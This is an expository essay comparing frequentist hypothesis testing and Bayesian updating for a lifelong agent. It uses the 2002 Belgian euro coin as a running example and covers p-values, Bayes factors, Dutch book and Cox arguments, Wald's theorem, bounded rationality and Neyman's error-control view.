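# How a lifelong agent should choose between frequentist hypothesis testing and Bayesian updating

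## Is this coin fair? Two families of method and the choice between them

Statistical inference is the practice of drawing general conclusions from data, such as whether a drug works or a coin is fair. Its methods fall into two main families. Frequentists treat a probability as a long-run frequency and judge a procedure by how often it would lead to error. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it by a fixed rule as data come in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains that a hypothesis about a coin is either true or false, so it has no frequency, and only someone who treats probability as belief can call it "70% probable".

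An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, whether a person, a laboratory or a computer program. A lifelong agent faces an open-ended stream of inference problems and keeps what it learned from earlier ones. Its position is harder than that of a statistician with one study to analyse, who can choose a family of methods once, because the agent has to choose each time a problem arrives. A single coin can show what the methods are and why the choice matters.

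In January 2002, just after euro coins entered circulation, newspapers reported that a Belgian one-euro coin seemed to favour heads. The Irish Times reported in *Heads a better bet than tails when you toss the euro coin* that two Polish mathematicians, Tomasz Gliszczynski and Waclaw Zawadowski, and their students had spun the coin 250 times and got 140 heads. Barry Blight, a statistics lecturer at the London School of Economics, told the Guardian that the result was "very suspicious" because a fair coin would give a result that extreme less than 7% of the time. David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist, used the story in a textbook exercise, asking whether these data give evidence that the coin is biased.

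### Testing the coin

A frequentist test begins with a null hypothesis, which is the hypothesis under test. Here it is that each spin lands heads with probability one half, independently of the others. If so, the probability of exactly k heads in 250 spins is

P(k) = C(250, k) × (1/2)²⁵⁰,

where C(250, k) is the number of orders in which k heads can fall among 250 spins. A fair coin gives 125 heads on average, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 7.9. The Belgian coin gave 15 more than the average, just under two standard deviations.

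The probability of exactly 140 heads is small, about 0.8%, but that means little by itself, since even the most likely count, 125, has a probability of only 5%. Frequentists therefore add up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. This sum is the p-value. Because a bias could go either way, the two-sided p-value covers 140 or more heads and 110 or fewer. *Slaying The Mythical p* (2017), a blogger's worked solution to MacKay's exercise, gives the sum as 0.0664, which is Blight's "less than 7%".

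The agent fixes a threshold beforehand, conventionally 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. The p-value here is 0.0664, so the agent does not reject the null hypothesis. With one more head, the p-value would have been 0.0497, and the agent would have declared the coin biased.

That threshold limits the rate of type I errors, which are rejections of a true null hypothesis. A fair coin gives at least 141 heads or at most 109 in 4.97% of runs, so that is the test's type I error rate. A type II error is a failure to reject a false null hypothesis, and its rate depends on how biased the coin is. If the true chance of heads is 0.56, the share in the data, 250 spins lead to rejection only about 48% of the time. This 48% is the test's power against 0.56, and the remaining 52% is the type II error rate. Against a chance of 0.60, the power is about 89%. The failure to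 reject is therefore poor grounds for calling the coin fair. An agent that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 0.56 chance of heads would need roughly 540 spins.

The agent can also report a range. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed share:

0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 250), or about 0.498 to 0.622.

One half lies just inside the interval, which agrees with the test. The 95% describes the procedure. If someone ran the experiment many times and made an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the 95% does not describe this particular interval, which either contains the true value or doesn't.

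### Updating on the coin

A Bayesian starts from a prior, the probabilities that the agent gives to the hypotheses before it takes the data into account. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Combining the two yields the posterior, the probabilities after the data. For two hypotheses the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor,

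where the Bayes factor is the ratio of the two likelihoods. Only the outcome that occurred, 140 heads, enters the calculation. The more extreme outcomes that make up most of the p-value play no part.

For the fair coin the likelihood is P(140), or 0.00836. The likelihood for "biased" is undefined until the agent specifies how biased the coin might be. One simple choice is a uniform alternative, which spreads belief evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1. All 251 possible counts of heads are then equally probable, so the likelihood is 1/251, or 0.00398. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the “Unfair” Euro Coin*, a set of slides based on a note by MacKay, Hamaker divides 0.00398 by 0.00836 and gets 0.476, which is a Bayes factor of about 2.1 to 1 in favour of the *fair* coin.

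This reverses Blight's impression. A coin of unknown bias could easily have landed heads 30 or 220 times, so the uniform alternative puts most of its probability on counts far from 140. The fair-coin hypothesis concentrates its probability around 125, and 140 is not very far from that.

The agent's final belief depends on its prior. If it starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the coin is fair, its posterior odds are 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%. *Bayesian Testing*, a set of university course notes on the same coin, gives the same figure and notes that a move from 50% to 68% is not strong evidence. An agent that starts at 99 to 1 for fairness ends at about 208 to 1, or 99.5%.

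The uniform alternative is easy to criticise because it gives weight to chances that hardly anyone expects, such as heads one time in ten. Hamaker therefore also tries the alternative that fits the data best, a chance of heads of exactly 0.56. Each head multiplies the odds for this alternative against fairness by 0.56/0.50 = 1.12, and each tail multiplies them by 0.44/0.50 = 0.88. Over 140 heads and 110 tails, 1.12¹⁴⁰ × 0.88¹¹⁰ comes to about 6.1. Hamaker calls this alternative "a cheating prior", which is fair because the agent could have picked 0.56 only after seeing the data. No alternative about the chance of heads can do better, so the evidence for bias is at most about 6 to 1. An agent that started from even odds would end up 86% sure of bias, while one that started from 99 to 1 for fairness would still be 94% sure that the coin is fair. Hamaker also tries alternatives that cluster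 symmetrically around one half, some tightly and some loosely, and the most favourable of them beats fairness by only 1.94 to 1.

The p-value and the Bayes factor do not move in step, as a few other counts make plain:

| Heads in 250 spins | Two-sided p-value | Bayes factor, 0.56-style best fit against fair | Bayes factor, uniform alternative against fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.066 | 6 to 1 for bias | 2.1 to 1 for fairness |
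| 141 | 0.0497 | 8 to 1 for bias | 1.6 to 1 for fairness |
| 145 | 0.013 | 25 to 1 for bias | 1.9 to 1 for bias |
| 152 | 0.0008 | about 360 to 1 for bias | about 27 to 1 for bias |

At 141 heads, an agent that tests at 5% declares the coin biased, while an agent that updates from even odds on the uniform alternative thinks it 62% likely to be fair. (With very large samples the gap can become extreme, a result that statisticians call Lindley's paradox.)

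### Two different questions

Both agents have calculated correctly. The p-value is how often a fair coin would give a result at least this extreme, while the posterior is the probability that the coin is fair, given the 140 heads. Getting from the p-value to the posterior requires information about how common biased coins are, which the spins don't provide.

Suppose the agent tests 1,000 coins, spinning each 250 times, and 990 are fair while 10 have a 0.56 chance of heads. It will wrongly reject about 49 fair coins and rightly reject about 5 biased ones, so about nine in ten of its rejections are mistakes. If instead 500 coins are fair and 500 are biased, it will reject about 25 fair coins and 238 biased ones, and fewer than one in ten rejections will be mistakes. The type I error rate is 5% in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with students who claim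 to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. It uses the usual name, the base-rate fallacy, for the mistake of reading an error rate as a degree of belief.

The reverse mistake is to expect a posterior to come with an error rate. An agent that starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a coin is fair, and whose only alternative is a 0.56 chance of heads, needs 152 heads before it thinks bias is more likely than not. If half of the coins it meets are biased to that degree, it will fail to recognise about 93% of the biased ones. Its reasoning is consistent, but its prior doesn't match the proportion of biased coins it meets.

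The two families sometimes produce nearly the same numbers but interpret them differently. Starting from a uniform prior over the chance of heads, *Bayesian Testing* obtains a 90% credible interval (a range that holds 90% of the posterior probability) from 0.51 to 0.61. The 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.62, almost the same as the confidence interval, but only the Bayesian may say that the true value lies in the range with 95% probability. The 90% credible interval excludes 0.5, although the Bayes factor favoured fairness. These results are consistent because the prior behind the interval gave no special weight to 0.5, whereas the comparison of hypotheses gave "exactly fair" its own prior probability.

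In *Statistical “reforms” without philosophy are blind (v update)* (2015), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo distinguishes two jobs for probability, measuring the support for a hypothesis and controlling a method's long-run errors, and adds a third, gauging how well tested a claim is. Jerzy Neyman, who built the theory of type I and type II errors with Egon Pearson, at first insisted that his tests were rules for behaviour and had nothing to do with how believable a hypothesis is. *Likelihoods* describes a smaller school, the likelihoodists, who want only a measure of relative evidence. They would report the 6 to 1 without combining it with prior odds.

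Frequentists and Bayesians disagree less about the mathematics than about the philosophy. Neyman and Pearson proved that for two exact hypotheses, such as a probability of heads of 0.50 and one of 0.56, the most powerful test at a given type I error rate is one that rejects the null hypothesis when the likelihood ratio passes a threshold. That ratio is also the Bayes factor. Much of the dispute is about how to choose the threshold. A frequentist chooses it for the error rate it produces, while a Bayesian chooses it by weighing the prior odds and how bad each mistake would be.

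### The meta-level choice

The meta-level choice is the decision about which inference procedure to use. At time t, the agent receives a question q, along with some data or the means to collect them. It has background knowledge K, a budget b of time and computing, and a stock M of procedures, which might include a test at the 5% level, an update from a uniform prior and a 95% confidence interval. Formally, the meta-level choice is a rule that takes q, K and b and returns one procedure from M, which the agent then runs on the data. The problem is to find the rule that serves the agent best over the whole stream of questions.

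Bayesians and frequentists disagree about what makes a rule "best". A Bayesian would compare rules by their expected results, averaged over the questions the agent thinks it is likely to meet, while a frequentist would want a guarantee that holds whatever the questions are. The disagreement about the coin thus recurs in the choice of rule, and it is not obvious that any neutral standard can settle it there.

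*Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) defines a lifelong agent as one that starts each task with the knowledge it held at the end of the previous one and aims for the best expected performance over the entire sequence. *Agents in the Large* (2026) distinguishes this from "long-horizon" work, which is long only within a single task.

Memory matters to the choice because it can supply the prior. An agent that knows the history of coin *tossing* has good reason to start with odds near 99 to 1 that a coin is fair. *CHANCE News 11.01* (Snell, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) lists three long runs of tosses: the Count de Buffon got 2,048 heads in 4,040, Karl Pearson 12,012 in 24,000, and John Kerrich 5,067 in 10,000. But the Polish students spun their coin, and spun coins can be far less even. *CHANCE News 11.02* (Snell, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) reports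 913 heads in 2,000 spins of American pennies on a smooth table, nearly four standard deviations below half. Another teacher's students, using pennies from the 1960s, got heads in only 34% of 5,520 spins. The editors also spun Belgian euros 2,000 times and concluded that these coins do come up heads more often than tails. An agent that remembered these results would not use a prior based on tosses for a coin that was spun.

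The repetitions behind a p-value are imaginary for a scientist who does one experiment, but a lifelong agent actually carries them out. If it tests thousands of true null hypotheses at 5%, it will wrongly reject about one in twenty of them and have to live with the consequences. The tests can be of different coins, or of other things entirely, as long as each keeps to its stated error rate. *Bayesian Flame* quotes a comic dialogue by the statistician Larry Wasserman that makes this point. In it, a scientist named Pennypacker has published thousands of Bayesian 95% intervals, and later measurements reveal that only 3% of them contained the truth. "I guaranteed coherence not coverage!" his adviser protests. The story is invented and extreme, but Bayes' rule doesn't rule out such a result.

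Limited time and computing resources also affect the choice of method. *ReLiveGym* (2026), which tests AI agents over weeks of recorded events, gives each task a fixed budget and time horizon, in a world that keeps changing whether or not the agent is watching. Either calculation about the coin takes a computer almost no time. With a large space of hypotheses, however, a full Bayesian update may be infeasible, and the agent must then choose among approximations and methods that need less computation.

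The agent also chooses its method at run time, while it is working, rather than when it is being designed. A statistician planning a clinical trial can write down the analysis before any data exist. At run time the question and the data may arrive together, as they did for readers of The Guardian, and an agent that looks at the data before choosing a test can mislead itself. Suppose it sees that heads are ahead and only then opts for a one-sided test, which counts just the outcomes with at least that many heads. The p-value halves to 0.033 and the agent rejects fairness. Had tails been ahead, it would have tested on that side. It therefore rejects every coin that shows 139 or more of either face, which happens to almost 9% of fair coins rather than the intended 5%. The agent's actual error rate depends on its whole rule for choosing a test, not only on the test it ends up using.

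Two views hold that the agent should choose between the methods before any particular question arises. Strict Bayesians say it should always update by Bayes' rule, because any other policy exposes it to bets it is sure to lose or does no better than some Bayesian policy. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* presents both arguments and disputes them. Defenders of error control say the agent should use procedures whose error rates it can bound whatever the world is like.

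Other views make the choice depend more on the problem. Followers of the philosopher Henry Kyburg would have an agent reason from how often coins of this sort are biased if it knows that frequency, and otherwise rely on what statistical tests and intervals can support. Another view is that the agent should choose whichever procedure it expects to bring its beliefs closest to the truth. Some statisticians decline to choose and look instead for methods that satisfy both standards. One example is the e-value, a measure of evidence that keeps its error guarantee even under optional stopping, where the agent uses the data so far to decide when to stop collecting more.

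## The view that an agent should always update by Bayes' rule

Strict Bayesians think that, whatever the question, an agent should hold degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and revise them by Bayes' rule. They regard other procedures as at best shortcuts to the same result. Their case rests mainly on the Dutch book theorem, Cox's theorem and Wald's complete class theorem.

### Dutch books

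A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Its first premise is that an agent that believes a claim to degree q regards q dollars as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of an agent that believes both a claim and its negation to degree 0.51. If the claim is "this coin is fair", the agent will pay $1.02 for the two bets. Exactly one of them pays $1, so the agent loses 2 cents whether or not the coin is fair.

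The second premise is the theorem that if an agent's prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The last premise is that exposure to a sure loss reveals a fault in the beliefs themselves.

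This covers beliefs at a single time. David Lewis extended the argument to updating, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is bent, so that its chance of heads is either 75% or 25%, and thinks the two equally likely. After one head, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 75% that the coin leans towards heads. This agent, however, plans to move only to 65%. Before the spin, a bookmaker sells it three bets, each at a price that it considers fair:

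| Bet | Price | Payment if won |
|---|---|---|
| The coin leans towards heads and the spin is heads | $37.50 | $100 |
| The spin is tails | $37.50 | $75 |
| The spin is heads | $5 | $10 |

The agent has paid $80. If the spin is tails, it collects $75 and loses $5. If the spin is heads, it collects $10 on the third bet, and the first bet becomes a plain bet that the coin leans towards heads. Under its new belief, the agent values that bet at $65, so it sells the bet back at that price and again loses $5. The bookmaker didn't need to know anything about the coin that the agent didn't know.

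The main objection is that the first premise claims too much. In the encyclopedia's full entry, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, Susan Vineberg points out that an agent can simply refuse to bet. It may also accept either of two bets but not both. For example, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either bet but not $4 on both. And a bookmaker who took the other side of each bet would give the incoherent agent a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". Vineberg concludes that the argument works better as a way to expose inconsistent evaluations than as a warning about losing money. Even that reading assumes that an agent's beliefs set the prices at which it would bet, and a frequentist who reports a p-value of 0.066 but declines to give any probability that the coin is fair hasn't named a price.

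The argument for updating is even narrower, because it only counts against *planning* to depart from Bayes' rule. The bookmaker has to know beforehand that the agent will move to 65%. This limit may matter little for a computer program, since its programmers usually choose the updating rule in advance. Forgetting is a bigger problem. In an example by William Talbott, a person who had spaghetti last night is nearly certain of it today, but expects in a year to give it a probability of only 10%, the rate at which they usually have spaghetti. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who disagrees in this way with their own future beliefs, but the disagreement is plainly reasonable. A lifelong agent that deletes old records is in the same position.

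### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox tried in 1946 to derive probability without mentioning bets. He assumed that an agent's belief in a claim, given some information, is a single real number. He also assumed that its belief in "not A" depends only on its belief in A, and that its belief in "A and B" depends only on its belief in A and its belief in B given A. If the functions that express these dependences are smooth enough, Cox argued, the numbers must be probabilities, perhaps on a different scale. Bayes' rule then takes one line, which *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) sets out. "A and B" is the same claim as "B and A", so

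P(A | C) × P(B | A, C) = P(B | C) × P(A | B, C),

and dividing both sides by P(B | C) gives the rule. Scientists still cite the theorem as settled. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) credits Cox with proving that probability is, under certain natural assumptions, "the unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths".

Cox's assumptions are too weak to guarantee that an agent's beliefs are probabilities. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, Halpern (2011) built a world of twelve possible outcomes and a set of beliefs about them that meets Cox's conditions, and even stricter ones, but can't be rescaled into probabilities. With probabilities, an agent that multiplies 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gets 3/19 whichever pair it multiplies first. In Halpern's world, combining the first pair first gives 3/19, but combining the last pair first gives very slightly less.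 Cox's proof requires the result to be the same either way, and it establishes this only for triples of beliefs that occur together in one chain of claims. A world with finitely many outcomes has few such chains, and this triple doesn't occur in any of them.

Halpern describes two repairs. One adds an endless supply of independent fair coins to the world, so that beliefs of nearly every strength occur in nearly every combination. The other requires the agent to use one scale of belief, and the same rules of combination, for every subject. A single scale suits a lifelong agent because its questions come from many subjects and it may want to compare its confidence across them. Both repairs rule out agents that recognise only a few grades of confidence. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) reaches a similar result by instead requiring that a logic of uncertainty preserve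 certain properties of ordinary propositional logic.

Halpern did not think the counterexample was a reason to give up probability, which has other justifications. But even a repaired theorem does not determine the prior. It also only relates beliefs given different information. Concluding that an agent should update by Bayes' rule requires a further premise, that an agent which learns B should adopt the belief it previously held *given* B.

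### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's theorem, from the 1940s, concerns the performance of decision procedures, which are rules that turn data into actions. A procedure's risk is its average loss in a given state of the world. One procedure dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it, and Bayes if it has the lowest average risk under some prior.

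Suppose the coin's chance of heads is either 0.50 or 0.56, and both mistakes are equally bad. A test's risk is its type I error rate if the coin is fair and its type II error rate if it is biased. A test that ignores the last 150 of the 250 spins is inadmissible, because a test that uses all 250 can do better on one error rate without doing worse on the other. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) explains that every admissible procedure is Bayes when there are finitely many states. Conversely, a Bayes procedure is admissible if its prior gives every state some probability.

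Frequentist tests are among the procedures that pass. The one-sided 5% test on 250 spins rejects fairness at 139 heads or more. An agent that starts with odds of 4 to 1 for fairness, and then acts on whichever hypothesis is more probable, uses the same threshold. But a policy of testing everything at 5% treats the same kind of coin as starting out probably fair or probably biased depending on the number of spins. With 1,000 spins, the one-sided test rejects fairness at 527 heads or more, the threshold an agent would use if it started with odds of more than 2 to 1 for bias.

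This inconsistency makes the agent miss more biased coins than it needs to. If half of its experiments have 250 spins and half have 1,000, the 5% policy wrongly rejects about 4.5% of fair coins and misses about 22% of biased ones. If the agent instead rejects whenever the Bayes factor for bias exceeds 2.5 to 1, whatever the number of spins, it still rejects about 4.5% of fair coins but misses only about 19% of biased ones. Frequentists should find this argument harder to dismiss than the Dutch book, since it uses only error rates. They can still answer that error rates shouldn't be averaged across experiments. Under the Bayesian policy, the type I error rate is about 7% in the small experiments and under 2% in the large ones, and someone who relies on a small experiment may want the 5% they were promised.

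Admissibility is also easy to satisfy. An agent that declares every coin fair, whatever the data, is admissible, because any rule that sometimes declares a coin unfair will sometimes do so when the coin is fair. That agent can also be a Bayesian. If its prior odds that the coin is fair are above about two trillion to one, even 250 heads in 250 spins wouldn't change its mind. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) describes the criterion as "admittedly weak". Wald's theorem implies that a good procedure corresponds to some prior, but it doesn't help the agent find that prior.

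With infinitely many states, the link between admissible and Bayes procedures can break. Wald needed technical conditions, such as a compact set of states (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its limits). The coin causes no difficulty, since its chance of heads lies between 0 and 1 inclusive. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) notes that Lucien Le Cam later removed or relaxed several of Wald's conditions. In larger problems, some admissible procedures aren't Bayes for any ordinary prior. Duanmu and colleagues restore an exact match by allowing priors that give some states an infinitely small but positive probability, but such priors are of little use to an agent that has to write its prior down.

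### A law or a tool

These theorems leave out the effort of computing, and an exact update is often out of reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* that this is no objection to Bayes' rule if one treats it as a law, meaning a standard for judging methods. A toolbox-thinker sees p-values and likelihood ratios as tools, each good for some jobs, and suspects that anyone who praises a single method hasn't learned the others. A law-thinker claims that there is a best possible result, whether or not anyone can reach it. Every maze that has a way through has a shortest path, even if a walker with a poor memory does better to keep one hand on the wall. No heat engine can beat the efficiency of the ideal Carnot engine, which nobody can build. Yudkowsky thinks Bayes' rule is a law in this sense, so the agent may use any tool it likes, but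 no other way of updating has a higher expected score. *Law-Thinking*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, adds that people can use Bayes' theorem as a tool without accepting it as a standard.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a 2025 reply on the same forum, accepts that Bayesian methods are often useful but denies that they are the standard for all other methods. Its author argues that coherence is all or nothing, so an agent that is only approximately Bayesian loses the protection of the Dutch book and Cox arguments. The author thinks an ideal reasoner's priorities should be to approach the truth as data accumulate and to be right 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence. Bayes' rule does not guarantee either for every prior, but some frequentist methods guarantee the second even in small samples. The author considers the complete class theorem the best argument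 for Bayesianism, but notes that frequentists can use it too.

The sharpest disagreement is about which method approximates the other. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, gives unbiased estimates, so no proper prior yields it exactly. A Bayesian commenter answered that a very wide proper prior comes close enough for any practical purpose. The author replied that the Bayesian method is then approximating the frequentist one.

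Much of the dispute is about the word "expected". Yudkowsky's law is true when the agent calculates the expected score with its own probabilities, but those may be poor. In a world where half the coins are biased, the earlier agent that started at 99 to 1 for fairness misjudges about 46% of all coins, while an agent using the one-sided 5% test misjudges about 23%. The law-thinker can reply that the test acts like a prior of 4 to 1, so the more accurate agent was still following a Bayesian rule, with a better prior. That is correct, but the agent's success depended on its prior, and the law does not determine which prior to choose.

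### Counting the cost of thinking

Bayesians can use hypothesis tests without giving up their principle. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which is maximising expected utility, from type II rationality, which is maximising expected utility after accounting for the time and computing that thinking takes. (The names have nothing to do with type I and type II errors.) If a 5% test takes a second and a full update takes a week, a type II agent may well choose the test.

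Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald expressed this idea as a formula. A computation has value only because it may change what the agent does. Its value is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose afterwards, minus the expected utility of the action it would choose now, minus the utility lost by delaying.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a coin is fair. Keeping a biased coin would cost it $10, and discarding a fair one would cost $2. The expected loss is $1 for keeping the coin and $1.80 for discarding it, so for now the agent would keep it. A longer analysis has a 10% chance of raising the probability of bias to 55% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 5%. In the first case the agent would discard the coin, with an expected loss of 90 cents, and in the second it would keep the coin, with an expected loss of 50 cents. The average expected loss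 is 54 cents, down from $1, so the analysis is worth 46 cents before subtracting its cost. An analysis that could only move the probability of bias to between 5% and 15% would be worth nothing, because the agent would keep the coin anyway.

On this view, the agent should run a test, like any other computation, when the expected benefit justifies the computation required. A frequentist would find this a strange defence of testing, since the agent values the test for its expected payoff and may change the threshold whenever the stakes change.

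The obvious objection is an infinite regress. Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so if the agent must first decide whether the estimate is worth making, it faces the same problem one level up.

Russell and Wefald's answer was to keep the estimates rough and quick to compute. In their simplest version, the agent values each computation as if it would act immediately afterwards, so it undervalues computations that are useful only in combination. Another answer is to judge the whole program rather than each of its decisions. A fixed policy such as "test at 5% unless more than $100 is at stake" takes almost no computation at run time, and its designer can evaluate how well an agent following it would do. Russell later called this standard bounded optimality. A lifelong agent can also record which computations changed its actions and what it gained from them, then reuse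 one estimate across thousands of later problems.

These answers stop the regress in practice, but at some level the agent still follows a rule that it hasn't evaluated. "Always update by Bayes' rule" therefore becomes a standard for comparing agents rather than a description of what the agent does at every step. This is close to what Yudkowsky means by a law.

### Laskey's bounded Bayesian

Kathryn Laskey, a systems engineer at George Mason University, asked what theory should govern how an agent builds and replaces its models. The usual justifications of Bayes' rule assume that the agent has coherent beliefs about everything, but a real agent works with a small model of the matter at hand. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 1992) treats the agent's search through small models as an approximation to a larger Bayesian calculation that the agent cannot carry out. The agent forecasts with one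 model at a time. At each step it draws a rival model and keeps whichever of the two has the higher posterior probability.

If the set of models is finite and contains the true one, and the agent returns to every model infinitely often, its forecasts converge to those of the full calculation. However, the agent has to remember all its past data to score each new rival. Laskey also analysed an agent that forgets and compares models only on data that arrived after it drew the rival. That agent never settles permanently, although longer trial periods make it less likely to be using a bad model.

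This procedure always needs a rival to compare with. Bayes' rule divides belief among the hypotheses on the agent's list, and if the list has one entry, that entry keeps a probability of 100% however badly it predicts. In a companion paper, Laskey (1992), in *Bayesian Meta-Reasoning*, proposed a statistic that can cast doubt on a model without naming a replacement. Each observation gets a score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The statistic compares the average score with the average that the model itself predicts:

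W = (average score − predicted average) / (S / √n),

where S is the standard deviation of the observed scores and n is their number. If the model is right, W behaves in large samples roughly like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value beyond about 2 in either direction is a warning.

Suppose the agent's model gives heads a probability of 0.6, and 100 tosses produce 50 heads. With natural logarithms, a head scores ln 0.6 = −0.511 and a tail scores ln 0.4 = −0.916. Then:

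- predicted average: 0.6 × (−0.511) + 0.4 × (−0.916) = −0.673
- observed average: 0.5 × (−0.511) + 0.5 × (−0.916) = −0.714
- standard deviation of the scores: 0.204

This gives W = −0.0405 / 0.0204, or about −1.99. An ordinary z-test, which divides the gap between the observed and predicted shares of heads by its standard error, gives −0.1 / 0.049 = −2.04. The two results nearly agree because, with two outcomes, the difference between the two possible scores multiplies both the top and the bottom of W and cancels. This leaves a z-test that takes its standard error from the data rather than from the model.

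By the same algebra, W is undefined for a fair-coin model, which is the model this agent wants to check. The model gives heads and tails the same probability, so every toss scores ln 0.5 = −0.693. The observed average then equals the predicted average, the scores have no spread, and W is 0/0, even if the coin lands heads 250 times in a row. Scoring the tosses in pairs, by the number of heads in each pair, makes W computable but barely helps, because a coin with a 0.56 chance of heads gives exactly one head in 49.3% of pairs, against 50% for a fair coin. An agent that wants to check a fair-coin model should use the ordinary z-test.

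Laskey points out that W can also fail to detect a wrong model if the agent estimated the model's probabilities from the same data, because the average score then approaches the predicted average whether or not the model is right. An agent that fits a probability of 0.56 to the 250 spins of the Belgian euro will get W = 0, even if the heads came in long streaks that independent spins would be very unlikely to produce. Laskey proposes scoring subsets of the data separately. For the coin, one subset could be the spins that followed a head, which would include too many heads if the coin were streaky. If the agent checks many subsets, some will seem to contradict the model by chance.

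Laskey describes the interpretation of W as neither classical nor traditionally Bayesian. The calculation is a significance test, but the agent should treat a large W as a reason to look for alternative models or ask a human for help, not as a reason to believe that the model is false. With a threshold of 2, about one correct model in twenty will trigger a needless search, so the right threshold depends on how much effort a search takes and how valuable a better model would be.

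## The view that an agent should control its error rates

Laskey's bounded Bayesian uses a significance test only as an alarm. Defenders of error control think the agent should rely on such procedures throughout, because a statistician can work out in advance how often each one will lead to an error.

### Inductive behaviour

Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, divided the last stage of a study into three steps. The scientist thinks of hypotheses, deduces what each implies about the data, and decides what to do. Only the second is reasoning, and it is deductive. The third is an "act of will", such as deciding to treat a coin as biased until further experiments are done. Neyman therefore considered "inductive reasoning" a misnomer and proposed "inductive behavior" instead.

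He also denied that beliefs determine actions. Before a pleasure flight, he firmly believed that the plane would not crash, but he still bought insurance. He thought that beliefs are personal, so it is useless to regulate them with a formula such as Bayes' rule. But a statistician can study what happens to people who adopt a given rule of action.

Neyman thought the significance threshold should depend on the problem. He criticised Ronald Fisher, who popularised significance tests, for applying a 1% threshold automatically. Neyman suggested 0.1% when a false rejection would be grave, and thought 5% might be better than 1% when the change would raise the power from below one half to 80%. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) also let the stakes determine which hypothesis to test, since he defined the type I error as the more important one to avoid. The maker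 of a food additive may test the hypothesis that it does not cause cancer, while a consumer should test the hypothesis that it does. By the same reasoning, an agent that loses $10 by keeping a biased coin and $2 by discarding a fair one should test the hypothesis that the coin is biased.

Such rules are appealing because their error rates hold whatever the truth is. A 95% confidence interval contains the true chance of heads 95% of the time, whether that chance is 0.50, 0.56 or 0.70, but a 95% Bayesian credible interval may not. Suppose an agent's prior carries as much weight as 1,000 earlier tosses, half of them heads, and it then spins a coin with a 0.56 chance of heads 250 times. Its 95% credible interval will contain 0.56 in fewer than one run in a thousand. The agent's intervals contain the truth 95% of the time when averaged over coins drawn from its prior, but a coin with a 0.56 chance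 of heads is unusual under that prior.

Frequentists can also question whether the complete class theorem judges procedures by the right standard. Spanos (2016), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, argues that admissibility compares average losses across every possible state of the world, while a frequentist wants to learn about the one state that produced the data. On this view, the rule that declares every coin fair is admissible only because the criterion counts its good performance in a world that may not be the actual one.

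### Living through the long run

Neyman often heard scientists object that an error rate means something only to a person who tests the same hypothesis many times. He replied that the tests can all be different. Over a long sequence of tests in astronomy, traffic, medicine or any other field, the share of true hypotheses that people reject will be close to the average of the thresholds they chose. If an agent tests 300 true hypotheses at 1%, 200 at 5% and 100 at 10%, it should expect 3 + 10 + 10 = 23 false rejections, or 3.8% of the 600. Neyman invited sceptics to make up a few hundred such situations and check the result on a computer.

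Neyman's argument is stronger for a lifelong agent because it runs the whole sequence of tests itself. The agent will base later conclusions on its mistaken rejections, and an outsider can check its past decisions wherever the truth later becomes known.

The guarantee depends on how the agent collects and analyses its data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated a researcher who looked at the data 100 times during each study and stopped at the first p-value below 5%. When there was no real effect, 37.6% of the studies ended in a false positive. Dependence between tests is a separate problem. If an agent judges a thousand coins with the same faulty spinning machine, its errors may all occur together.

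### Severity

Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, argues that Egon Pearson, Neyman's collaborator, did not share the behavioural view. According to Mayo, their tests grew out of a wish to learn what causes experimental results, and being right often enough was never the whole aim. Even Neyman may have meant less by "inductive behavior" than the phrase suggests. *Neyman distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015) quotes de Finetti's remark that the phrase was for Neyman "simply a slogan", which became more substantial with Wald's work.

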